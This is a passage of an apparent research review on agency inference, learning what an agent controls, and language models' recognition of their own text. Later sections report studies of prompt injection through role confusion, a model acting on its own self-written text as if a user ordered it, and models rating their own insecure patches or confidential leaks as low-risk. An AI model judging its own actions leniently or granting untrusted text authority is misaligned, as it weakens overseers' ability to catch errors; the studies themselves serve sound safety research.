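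Tan's agent observes three masses on springs and applies a known force to one of them. Its prior is that it controls exactly one mass, but it has no information about which. For each mass, it estimates how strongly its force affects the motion and how large the remaining prediction error is. Expectation-maximisation then alternates between computing the probability that each observation came from the agent's force rather than some other cause and re-estimating what each cause's effects look like. The probability assigned to the agent's own force serves as its sense of agency over that mass.

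Tan ran 1,000 trials of 20 seconds in each condition, and repeated the conditions with a weaker prior without the "exactly one" constraint. The table gives the share of time that the agent attributed a mass to itself.

| Condition | Mass attributed | "Exactly one" prior | Weaker prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other masses move differently | own | 99.9% | 91.9% |
| The same, with a noisy view of its own mass | own | 98.1% | 68.1% |
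| Another mass moves in synchrony, noisy view of its own | wrong one | 88.7% | 42.5% |
| The same, with the other mass 10% lighter | wrong one | 95.5% | 40.2% |
| The other mass lags by half a second, noisy view of its own | own | 68.6% | 54.9% |

The constraint made the agent more decisive, which helped when the evidence favored the right mass but hurt when it favored the wrong one. (The 95.5% is probably a little off, because the shares in that condition add up to about 105%.) Tan also tried a simple regression with no prior. In every condition, it always attributed the agent's own mass to the agent, but it also attributed any other moving mass to the agent most or all of the time. Compared with this regression, the prior helped in clear settings only by reducing false attributions of the other masses to the agent.

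The illusion was a reasonable inference from the data. In the synchronous condition, the wrong mass moved just as the agent's force would have moved it, and the agent saw it more clearly than its own mass. The agent also pushed in a fixed rhythm that the outside force shared, and it never varied its push to see which mass responded.

### A sense of control that changes behaviour

Both of these models treat agency as a conclusion drawn from evidence. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built an agent that uses a related estimate to decide what to do next. This estimate is the agent's sense of control, meaning how far it is managing to act as intended, which they treat as one part of the sense of agency.

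The agent has two layers. The upper one selects a goal, such as a position to steer towards, and the lower one makes the movements and compensates for disturbances. The lower layer updates its sense of control by the same rule as Kahl and Kopp's digit-writing system, moving it a fraction K of the way towards the latest evidence at every step, where the evidence here is the likelihood of the observed movement given the intended one. The upper layer keeps a slower estimate, which it adjusts every 50 milliseconds in steps of 0.1 to follow the lower layer's. If the slower estimate drops below a threshold, the agent switches to a different goal and waits 300 milliseconds before judging it.

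The task was a video game in which a spaceship descends at a fixed speed and the agent steers left or right to avoid walls and obstacles. Some stretches push the ship sideways. Wall colour marks some of this drift, while other drift is random or unmarked. Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing each of six game situations with the lower layer alone and with nine combinations of K and the threshold.

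Switching strategy tended to raise the agent's sense of control but didn't reliably improve its steering. A higher threshold led to more switches but no fewer crashes. The agent crashed least when K was 0.5, which gave equal weight to the upper layer's strategy and the lower layer's reactions. This is weak evidence that the sense of control itself helped, because K also determines how the agent compensates for drift, and each setting had only one run per situation.

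### Where an order could enter

None of these models includes an order, but an order could affect the inference by changing the prior, the prediction, or the precision given to a cue. Each change has a different effect on the cup example, starting from a prior of 0.5.

| Change made by the order | Posterior if the error was 1 | Posterior if the error was 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| The prior falls to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
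| The prediction gets worse, adding 1 to the error | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| The spread of self-caused errors doubles to 2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Lower precision reduces inferred agency after a good match but increases it after a poor one, because a mismatch is weaker evidence of another cause when predictions are expected to be inaccurate. An experiment that varied the prediction error could therefore identify the effect of precision. A lower prior and a worse prediction would both reduce inferred agency, so telling them apart would require measuring the prediction error itself.

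In Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, the prior is the belief that the key press causes the tone. An order gives nobody a reason to doubt this, even though the prior seems the most natural place for orders to have an effect. People under orders make the same finger movement and hear the same tone, so their predictions need not get worse. They might instead doubt whether the outcome came from them or from whoever gave the order. Both contributed, but a rule with two exclusive causes can't express this, because any probability it gives to the commander reduces the agent's share. A model of orders would need a separate variable for where the action came from. Whether a lower value of that variable would amount to reduced ownership is a further question.

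Legaspi and colleagues do expect instructed and coerced actions to produce less agency. They connect this to the fluency of action selection, or how easily an agent settles on an action, and suggest measuring it in AI by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability of action i, and lower entropy means greater fluency. An agent torn evenly between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that favours an action at 95% has about 0.29. The difficulty is that a clear order usually makes the choice easier. It would lower the entropy and so predict more agency, the opposite of what Caspar and colleagues found in people. The review also links agency to having more alternatives to choose from, which fits the human results better but tends to raise the entropy.

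The published models vary all three quantities, but for other reasons. Legaspi and Toyoizumi vary the prior and the precision, but use the same prior for voluntary and forced movements. Tan varies the strength of the prior, and also describes a robot by Ohata and Tani that comes closer to following someone else. When Ohata and Tani reduced the weight of the robot's prior beliefs, it imitated its human partner more, which they interpret as a lower sense of agency. However, the robot received no instructions, so its imitation was not obedience.

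In the spaceship model, the upper layer's goal sets the prediction that the lower layer acts to fulfil. If a person supplied that goal instead, the lower layer's sense of control would not change, provided the ship moved as intended.

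## How learning agents find out what they control

The models described so far begin with a forward model or a short list of possible causes. A program that receives only camera images, or the screen of a video game, has neither. Before it can attribute an outcome to itself, it has to find out which parts of its input respond to its actions.

A feature of the world is controllable for an agent if its next value depends on which action the agent takes. In symbols, feature i is controllable in state s if some pair of actions a and b gives

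P(s′_i | s, a) ≠ P(s′_i | s, b)

where s′_i is the value of the feature one step later. In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The chicken's position is controllable and the positions of the cars are not. Controllability can also come and go. In some games the joystick has no effect on a character in mid-jump, so the character's position is controllable only from the ground.

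### Recovering an action from its effect

Many methods for finding controllable features use inverse dynamics. An inverse dynamics model works in the opposite direction to a forward model: it takes two successive observations and recovers the action between them. If z and z′ are the network's internal representations of the two observations, a is the real action and â is the model's guess, the loss is

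L_inv = average of ‖â(z, z′) − a‖²

When the agent chooses between separate buttons, researchers usually replace the squared error with −log p(a | z, z′), which is small if the model gave a high probability to the button the agent pressed.

Suppose an agent moves a dot one step left (−1) or right (+1) equally often while clouds drift behind it, and a network learns to infer each action from the states before and after it, a task called inverse dynamics. A network that represents only the clouds can only guess the average action, 0, which gives a loss of 1. A network that represents the dot's position can subtract the old position from the new one and reach a loss of 0. Training therefore favors representing the dot's position. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used features learned through inverse dynamics to build a curiosity reward. The agent was rewarded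 for errors in predicting the next state, but only errors in those features counted, so random flicker in the background brought no reward.

The inverse loss gives the network no reason to keep the clouds, but it doesn't penalise them either. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, add a forward loss that does:

L = L_fwd + λ L_inv

Here L_fwd is the error in predicting z′ from z and a, and λ sets the weight of the inverse loss. Random background that gets into z makes z′ harder to predict, which raises L_fwd without lowering the inverse loss. The inverse loss is also necessary because, with L_fwd alone, the network could represent every image by the same list of numbers and predict perfectly without having learned anything, a failure known as collapse.

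In one test, the network represented each image with 64 numbers. The images showed a dot that the actions moved in two dimensions, and nearly all the variation in the representation lay along two directions. Adding a second dot that moved at random did not increase the number of directions. Another test used a triangle that could shift and turn. When the actions controlled both the shifting and the turning, a separately trained decoder could redraw a sharp triangle from the representation. When the turning was random, the decoder produced a blob averaged over all orientations. The information the network kept about an object therefore depended on how the actions could change that object.

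*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that inverse dynamics may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. In Freeway, for example, the chicken has to avoid cars it cannot control. The method can also keep things it should drop. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that uncontrollable features can correlate with the recorded actions if those actions follow a biased pattern. The pedestrian with the dead button would produce such data. The changing light would help the network infer the press, so it would treat the light as controllable.

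### Contingency-aware exploration

In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) used inverse dynamics to find the player's character in Atari games. Contingency awareness, a term from developmental psychology, here means recognizing that one's own actions affect some parts of the environment.

Their program divides the screen into a grid. For each cell (i, j), a network computes a score for every possible action, e(i, j), and an attention weight, α(i, j). The weights add up to 1, and the prediction is

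p(action) = softmax(Σ α(i, j) e(i, j))

where softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. To predict well, the network has to put its attention on cells that reveal the action, which in Freeway means the cell with the chicken. The program takes the cell with the largest weight as its location. It then gives itself a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that location, so a first visit earns 1 and a hundredth earns 0.1.

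Rewards are very rare in the game Montezuma's Revenge. After 100 million steps of training, a standard learning algorithm scored 13 points there, and the same algorithm with the location bonus scored 6,635. With a bonus for new screen images instead, it scored only 412, so most of the improvement came from counting locations. A stronger learning algorithm with the location bonus scored more than 11,000. A control version that used information from the game's memory scored 6,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same as the version that used the learned location. In Private Eye, however, the control version scored 24,296 and the version with the learned location scored only 5,316.

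The scores show that an agent benefits from locating where its actions take effect. They don't show that the program represents itself in any other way. The attention weights mark a place on the screen, and the program uses that place only to count visits.

### Splitting a world model in two

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, so that an agent can try out actions in the model before taking them. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, divide the state of such a model into a controllable part c and an uncontrollable part u:

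c′ depends on c and a

u′ depends on u

An inverse dynamics loss on c encourages it to represent whatever the action changes. In an earlier version, though, c sometimes captured everything and left u almost empty. Pan and colleagues therefore give the model a batch of hypothetical actions from the same state. They train the predictions for c to differ between actions and the predictions for u to stay the same, using the definition of controllability as a training signal.

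A strict division between what an agent controls and what it doesn't fails when other agents react to it. If a self-driving car cuts into the next lane, the drivers there brake. The model still treats their cars as uncontrollable, but at such moments it allows the controllable part, c, to influence the uncontrollable part, u.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits a representation of 192 numbers into 128 controllable and 64 uncontrollable ones. An inverse dynamics model recovers the action from the controllable numbers. A second model is trained to recover it from the uncontrollable numbers, and training penalises the representation whenever this second model succeeds. The agent plans using only the controllable numbers.

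The main test added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table compares the success rates with those of LeWorldModel, an earlier world model with no inverse dynamics, and of the undivided model from Ivashkov and colleagues.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWorldModel | Ivashkov and colleagues | Byrd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0 | 86% | 66% | 61% |
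| | 2 | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Pushing a block | 0 | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| | 2 | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| | 64 | not tested | 27% | 57% |
| Moving between two rooms | 0 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| | 2 | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| | 32 | not tested | 46% | 82% |

The split makes performance slightly worse on clean images but much better when distractions are heavy. On a fourth task, moving a cube with a robot arm, it made almost no difference even with 128 rectangles, because the arm's controller didn't need the current image. Oddly, the split model pushed blocks better with two rectangles than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the clean scene contained nothing uncontrollable, so useful information about the block ended up in the 64 numbers that planning ignores. They tested only one kind of distraction, in simulation, and assumed that the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable one, which wouldn't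 hold if a person were working next to the robot.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Inverse dynamics identifies what an action affects but not by how much. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, measure the size of the effect. They point out that an agent learning a forward model from experience only ever observes its own effects mixed with those of other causes. They describe a two-legged robot that learned a forward model while walking on flat ground. The model included the effects of gravity in the predicted effects of the robot's steps, so the robot would presumably stumble on Mars.

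Their solution is to choose one action, written ∅, that counts as doing nothing, such as leaving the joystick alone. A network f(x, a) learns to predict the total change in the observation after action a in situation x. The agent's own effect is then

effect of a = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

and f(x, ∅) is what would have happened anyway. The network is an ordinary forward model, and the subtraction separates the two causes. It works only if the training data include enough cases of doing nothing.

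Suppose a robot stands on a row of cells that form a conveyor belt. At each step, the belt carries the robot one cell to the right unless a wall blocks it. A ball also rolls one cell to the left each step. The robot can step left, step right or stay still. Each entry below gives the change in the robot's position, then the change in the ball's.

| Situation and action | Total change | Change after doing nothing | Effect of the action |
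|---|---|---|---|
| Open belt, steps right | +2, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, 0 |
| Open belt, steps left | 0, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Open belt, stays still | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Wall on the right, steps right | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

When the robot steps left on the open belt, it ends up in the cell where it began. The subtraction correctly gives the step an effect of −1, whereas comparing the robot's position before and after would give 0. At the wall, stepping right has no effect, so inverse dynamics cannot distinguish it from staying still.

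Wilkins and Stathis tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, balancing a pole on a cart, the network attributed gravity to the outside world and the push on the cart to the agent. In Freeway, it separated the chicken's movement from the traffic. In the third task, the agent could turn its view while standing on a platform that also turned. The network could separate the two rotations even when they cancelled out, though the platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next. The paper presents these results mainly as graphs and images, so the accuracy of the separation is hard to judge.

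Unlike a comparator, the network predicts outside causes explicitly, and any remaining error counts as a fault in the model. Someone also has to define what doing nothing means. The method assumes, too, that outside events would unfold the same way whatever the agent did. If the ball were an opponent who dodged whenever the robot stepped right, the subtraction would attribute the dodge to the robot, whereas Pan and colleagues would class it as uncontrollable.

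### Agency gain and matched noise

The small network that Ye studied predicts a signal with four channels, and the network's action adds to one of them. To measure the agency gain described earlier, Ye trains two predictors on the network's internal state, one of which also receives the action. The gain is the difference between their squared errors, and the prediction gap is the gain divided by the error of the predictor without the action. For example, if the error is 0.10 without the action and 0.02 with it, the gain is 0.08 and the gap is 80%.

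In a related experiment, Ye compared two versions of the network. In the causal version, the network's own state determined the action. In the control version, random noise with the same average, spread and correlation between successive values replaced the action. An extra training signal taught both networks to register whether an action was under way, and the causal network reached 95.3% accuracy and the control network 91.9%. Ye then removed the signal, froze the networks and ran them for another 5,000 steps. The causal network's accuracy was 94.9%, but the control network's fell to 53.9%, close to chance. In a separate test, Ye disconnected the action. The causal network recovered 74.8% of its earlier prediction accuracy and the control network 57.2%.

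Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own activity only as long as it is useful for prediction. The evidence is suggestive, but the causal network computes its action from the same state that the classifier reads, which may make its activity easier to detect whether or not it helps prediction. Ye reports using several random seeds only for a different comparison, so these figures probably come from a single run of each version.

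An agent can show agency gain without choosing its actions. The prediction gap was 98.8% when the actions were random and 80.7% when a trained policy selected them. In a second test, replacing the action with zero in the predictor's input multiplied the error by 17.32 under the trained policy and by 0.95 in the random phase. The 0.95 means little because the actions during that test were already close to zero.

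When Ye trained a policy directly to maximise agency gain, the policy settled on a nearly constant action. The gap between the two predictors then disappeared, because the one that wasn't given the agent's actions could learn to predict that action. Agency gain therefore measures how much it helps prediction to know how an agent's actions vary, so an agent that always did the same thing would score zero, however large its effect.

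### Inverse dynamics for language-model agents

Language models can train on inverse dynamics in words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, added it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for completed tasks. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For the inverse task, the model received its assignment, its recent history, two successive observations and a shuffled list of permitted actions, and had to pick the action that led from one observation to the other. A second task asked it to predict the next observation. The total loss was

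L = L_RL + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_inv

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and both weights shrink to zero during training.

The table gives the success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With state prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| With inverse dynamics | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| With both | 77.4% | 67.0% |

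Inverse dynamics alone accounted for most of the improvement in WebShop but didn't help in ALFWorld. Wang and colleagues note that ALFWorld's observations already contain hints about the action, which makes it too easy to infer. The two objectives together helped a 7-billion-parameter model less, raising its success rate from 77.6% to 80.4% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 68.6% in WebShop.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *UI-Oceanus* that training on inverse dynamics can make models worse at their tasks. They collected millions of steps by having a program click through WeChat mini-programs more or less at random, and trained models on these steps before teaching the models to carry out tasks. Models trained first on forward prediction chose exactly the right action 54.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for models that skipped this first stage and 48.2% for models trained first on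 inverse dynamics. Wu and colleagues think the inverse task was too easy and its answers contained too little information. They also trained on inverse dynamics as a separate stage, whereas Wang and colleagues gave it a small weight alongside the agent's real task. Both studies measured success at tasks, not whether the training changes how a model attributes outcomes to itself.

### Whose choice the action was

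All of these methods take the action as given. An agent that feeds in its own actions can use the methods to represent "my action caused this", but they have no variable for "this was my choice". Wilkins and Stathis build this into their definition by measuring the effect of do(A = a), an intervention that sets the agent's action to a regardless of what the agent observes or believes. On the conveyor belt, a step to the right has an effect of +1 whether the robot chose it, was ordered to take it or picked it by tossing a coin.

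A model can learn what is controllable regardless of who chose the actions it learns from. The block-pushing model from Byrd and colleagues learned this from recordings of expert demonstrations, without choosing any of the actions itself. Wu and colleagues teach what is possible in an interface before what a user wants, and *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) trains robot models on inverse dynamics before giving them any task. Researchers also use inverse models to work out the actions in unlabelled video, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes. A model that can label a stranger's movements does not necessarily represent them as its own. The agent attributes an action to itself because of how the builders connected the model to it.

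The builders could also give the network the source of the goal by adding an input q, which is 1 for an ordered action and 0 for a chosen one, and training f(x, a, q). But on the conveyor belt q doesn't affect where anything goes, so training no more encourages the network to retain q than to retain a randomly moving dot. Ye's control network suggests that even a representation instilled by extra training can fade if it serves no purpose. Inverse dynamics has another problem, because an order to step right reveals the action the network is meant to infer.

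The source could still affect the estimates in some settings. Suppose an overseer pushes the robot one cell to the right whenever it ignores an order to step right. Doing nothing under that order then also produces a change of +2, so the effect of obeying drops to zero. The robot would attribute less to itself under orders, but only because its action made less difference. This would not count as reduced ownership, which requires the causal part to stay the same.

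Agency gain could fall under orders for another reason. If both predictors receive the order and the agent always obeys, they can infer the action from the order, so being told the action adds nothing. The gain would be zero for ordered actions and positive for choices that the predictors couldn't foresee. This resembles the weaker registration that Caspar and colleagues found in people under orders. But a fixed habit would lower the gain just as much, so the measure would reflect how predictable the action was.

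To be more than a label, q would have to guide something the agent does later. For instance, if a step the agent was ordered to take goes wrong, the best response may be to query the order, but if the agent chose the step itself, it should revise its plan. Training on tasks that reward this distinction would give the agent a reason to track whether a step was ordered or chosen. Language-model agents already have much of the necessary information, since the prompts that Wang and colleagues use for inverse dynamics include the assignment. But the correct answer in that training is only the name of the action.

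## How language models recognise their own text, and how this changes their judgements

An agent that trains on inverse dynamics receives its own actions through a dedicated channel. A language model acts by writing, and it receives its earlier text in the same input stream as text from others. To attribute an action to itself, it therefore first has to identify which person or system wrote the text.

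A model's context can contain three cues to who wrote a piece of text. The first is the turn it appears in. If the model issued the command that deleted an office's old drafts, the command appears in an assistant turn. The second is style, because models have habits of wording. The third is an explicit statement, such as the user writing "you deleted the drafts this morning". In ordinary use the cues agree, but experimenters can make them conflict, for instance by pasting the model's own command into a user turn or telling the model that another program wrote it.

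### Turn markers against style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared how turn markers and style affect a model's activations. They trained role probes, which use a token's activations to estimate whether it belongs to the system, user, assistant or tool role, or to the private reasoning that many models write before they answer.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary web text, which belongs to no role. They made five identical copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the markers for a different role, so the probe could only learn what the markers change. Real conversations would be poor training material because user turns mostly contain questions and requests, and the probe could learn to detect questions instead of the effect of the markers.

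They then ran the probe on a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They changed the markers but not the words, and looked at the passages the model had originally written as reasoning.

| Markers around the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" for those passages |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| Everything marked as user text | 85% |

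With the correct markers, the user's text scored only 3% for "reasoning" and the model's answers 5%, so the probe separates the roles. But the markers made almost no difference to the scores of passages that sounded like reasoning. In a larger test of four models and 200 real conversations, users' text scored between 84% and 99.7% for "user" inside user markers, and still between 76% and 88% inside tool markers. This is a security problem because models can give untrusted text the authority of a trusted source.

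In a companion essay, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single feature meaning "this is my reasoning", which both the markers and the style activate. Their measurements don't show that the model represents the reasoning as its own, because a model could distinguish five roles without representing any of them that way.

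The essay also describes a mistake that can happen without an attacker. Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command, then act on it in a later turn as if the user had given it. A model that does this would be treating an action it initiated itself as one it was told to take.

The probe results have two limitations. The reasoning role separates unusually well in gpt-oss-20b, so the gardening result may be weaker in most other models. It is also unclear whether models use the direction the probe reads. Mogford, who reproduced the main results on the same model in 2026, steered along the probe's reasoning direction and saw no clear change in behaviour. But steering along a direction built specifically to change that behaviour hardly worked either, so the test was too weak to show whether the model uses the probe's direction. One of the original authors replied that the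 probe's directions are measurements downstream of the role feature, not its cause.

### The "self" direction in Llama-3-8B

Role probes detect what kind of turn a text resembles. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for something closer to a representation of authorship. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, they showed a small chat model either one text, asking whether the model had written it, or two texts, asking which one was the model's.

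The model relied partly on length, since it usually wrote more than the people did. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from human writing in the paired trials, but it could mostly no longer tell it from other chat models' writing. With single texts, it was right between 52% and 66% of the time across four datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The base model, which has no chat training, did no better than chance. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned what its own output is like during chat training.

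They then took 290 pairs in which the model had judged both texts correctly, and computed

v = average activations after its own texts − average activations after human texts

The researchers removed from v anything that only separated possible answers, such as "A" from "B" or "I" from "he". Adding v at a middle layer made the model claim to have written practically any text, and subtracting it made the model deny this. Removing v from the activations reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%. The researchers also added v only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to the answer, which they call colouring. The model then tended to claim the coloured text.

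This is good evidence that v affects claims of authorship. Adding it made no difference to an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't simply make the model agreeable. It is less clear what v represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical, so it could mean something like "the sort of thing a chat assistant writes". The method couldn't separate that meaning from "mine" because it used human writing as the contrast.

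### Recognition in later models

Later studies seem to contradict each other about whether models can recognise their own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten models mostly failed. Many gave nearly the same answer whatever they read. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than guessing.

Classifiers trained on activations do far better. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had models summarise news articles in a sentence or two, and trained a linear classifier to separate these summaries from human ones. They compared it with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

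perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to each token x_t. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth.

The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen summary by the model ranks above a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier and perplexity both scored above 99% when the original article and request came before the summary. Without them, the classifier still scored 99.2%, but perplexity fell to 47.9%. The activations therefore contain information about authorship, or at least about whether a machine wrote the text, beyond how predictable the text is.

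A model's activations can differ between its own text and other text without the model using that difference when asked who wrote something. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of about eight billion parameters on single texts, and their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. The researchers then worked out authorship from each model's last layer and edited the activations so that the model gave the matching answer, which raised the averages to 83%, 66% and 88%. They describe this as awakening an awareness that the model already had. That seems too strong to me, because the researchers had to use labelled examples to find out which activation patterns went with "self" and which with "other".

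Much of the disagreement about whether models recognise their own text comes from how researchers test them. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models in several formats. Typical accuracy was higher with two texts side by side than with one, and higher with texts in a user turn than in assistant turns. Putting texts in assistant turns labels them all as the model's own, which may be why it doesn't help.

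The researchers also asked the models which text was better, using almost the same prompt. When models compared two texts, the rate at which a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognised that text, depending on the kind of writing. Models often label text that seems good as their own. They recognise their own text easily when the other text is from a weak model, but score below chance when it is from a stronger one. Quality doesn't fully explain recognition, though, because when the researchers estimated accuracy against an equally strong writer, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance in the two-text format.

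St. Amand and colleagues then trained models to claim certain texts as their own and had them rank other answers. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to recognise its own text, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average. When it was trained to claim a Qwen model's text instead, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained the other way round, showed a smaller shift of 0.33 places. So a model can come to prefer text it has learned to claim, even if another model wrote it. However, the effect was largest when the training format most resembled the judging task, and the training may simply have taught the models to pick that kind of text. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly ranked its own answers lower after learning to recognise its own text.

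*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model could also recognise its own text by checking it against what it had been about to write.

### Self-attribution bias

Recognition matters most when models check their own work. For example, a coding agent may review its own patch (a proposed code change) before anyone merges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model rates the same action differently depending on which turn it appears in.

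In the baseline, the action appeared in a user turn of a new conversation, with a request to rate it. In the previous-turn format, the action was in an assistant turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single response. Some actions were on-policy, meaning the model had written them itself, and others came from people or other models.

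The study reports ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although its list contains eleven names. It covers several kinds of action:

- patches for real software problems, where the project's tests reveal whether the patch works
- insecure patches that models had written after following unsafe comments in the code
- responses to phishing emails, pop-ups and other situations on a computer
- leaks of confidential documents in a simulated company
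- simpler questions about ethics and facts

In the test of working and broken patches, the AUROC is the probability that the model rates a patch that passes its tests higher than one that fails. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model's own patches were in a user turn, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

The AUROC fell because the model's ratings rose more for broken patches, where the check was most needed, than for working ones. If every score had risen by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't have changed.

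When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in the assistant-turn formats. That comparison changes both the rater and the author, so it can't isolate the effect of authorship. A grid in which models rated their own and each other's patches is better evidence. There, putting a patch in an assistant turn raised its rating mostly when the rater had written the patch.

In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch after the change of format. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 when it appeared in a user turn, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction occurred but were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

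Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on how risky the model rated it. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user turn and told the model either that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. A model's average ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. But the same patches got clearly lower risk ratings when they appeared as the model's own earlier output.

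Results are less consistent for off-policy text, which the models did not write themselves. Models still changed their ratings in the phishing and pop-up scenarios. But in the study's ranking, three of ten models became more lenient on off-policy ethical essays and seven became harsher, one of them by 2.4 points. Putting text in an assistant turn evidently doesn't always make a model more lenient about it. The study also used short conversations and models from 2024 and 2025.

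Every model in the coding tests was asked to write a patch, so the tests can't show whether models judge their work more leniently when they chose to do it than when they were told to.

### When a label is enough

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a bare statement of authorship can matter after all. Because the style of a written answer might reveal its author, ten models instead each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. Each selection was labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and the label was false half the time.

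Selections labelled as the model's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than selections labelled as another model's. The true source changed the score by only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. All ten models favoured selections labelled as their own, though some mainly raised the scores of those selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of selections labelled as another model's. In a second test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility.

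This conflicts with Khullar and colleagues less than it seems. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Both studies are compatible with a small effect of stated authorship, which Chae and colleagues could detect because they had thousands of closely matched ratings. Judging stories is also a matter of taste, so a label can sway the score more than it can for a patch with an obvious security hole.

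Naming the author sometimes reduces favouritism. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%.

### One moral view, three possible owners

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) used claims about who had given an answer to shift models' opinions. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then picked an answer the model had not favoured and told the model that it, the user or another AI had previously given that answer. They counted the model as switching if it then gave this answer a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

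| Model | Planted as its own answer | Planted as the user's | Planted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models followed the planted answer much less often. They still switched to it more often when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as another AI's, with a gap ranging from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

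The prompt for the model's own answer began "Note that your previous answer was". Wang and Koch tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 dilemmas with four models. Pooled across the models, removing "your" significantly reduced switching, whereas removing "Note that" did not. The effect varied by model. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to cause switching. GPT-4o switched in 81% of trials with both phrases, but in only 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone. The two GPT-5.4 models hardly responded to either phrase.

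In a follow-up, the researchers argued for the model's original answer. Most models kept the planted answer in a quarter to a half of the cases where they had adopted it. GPT-4o kept it in about 24% of these cases, whether the answer was attributed to the model, the user or another AI. The attribution seems to affect whether a model adopts an answer, but not how likely it is to keep that answer when challenged.

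The planted statements were false, and the models had no record to check them against. A model could reasonably treat "your previous answer was 2" as evidence, since an earlier run of the same model might have had good reasons for answering 2. The experiment therefore measures how much weight a model gives to a claim about its past, not whether it can recognise a view as its own.

### Consistency, familiarity or "mine"

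Three explanations could account for these biases. A model may be keeping its output consistent with the text already in its context, it may prefer familiar text, or it may represent some text as its own and judge it more favourably for that reason.

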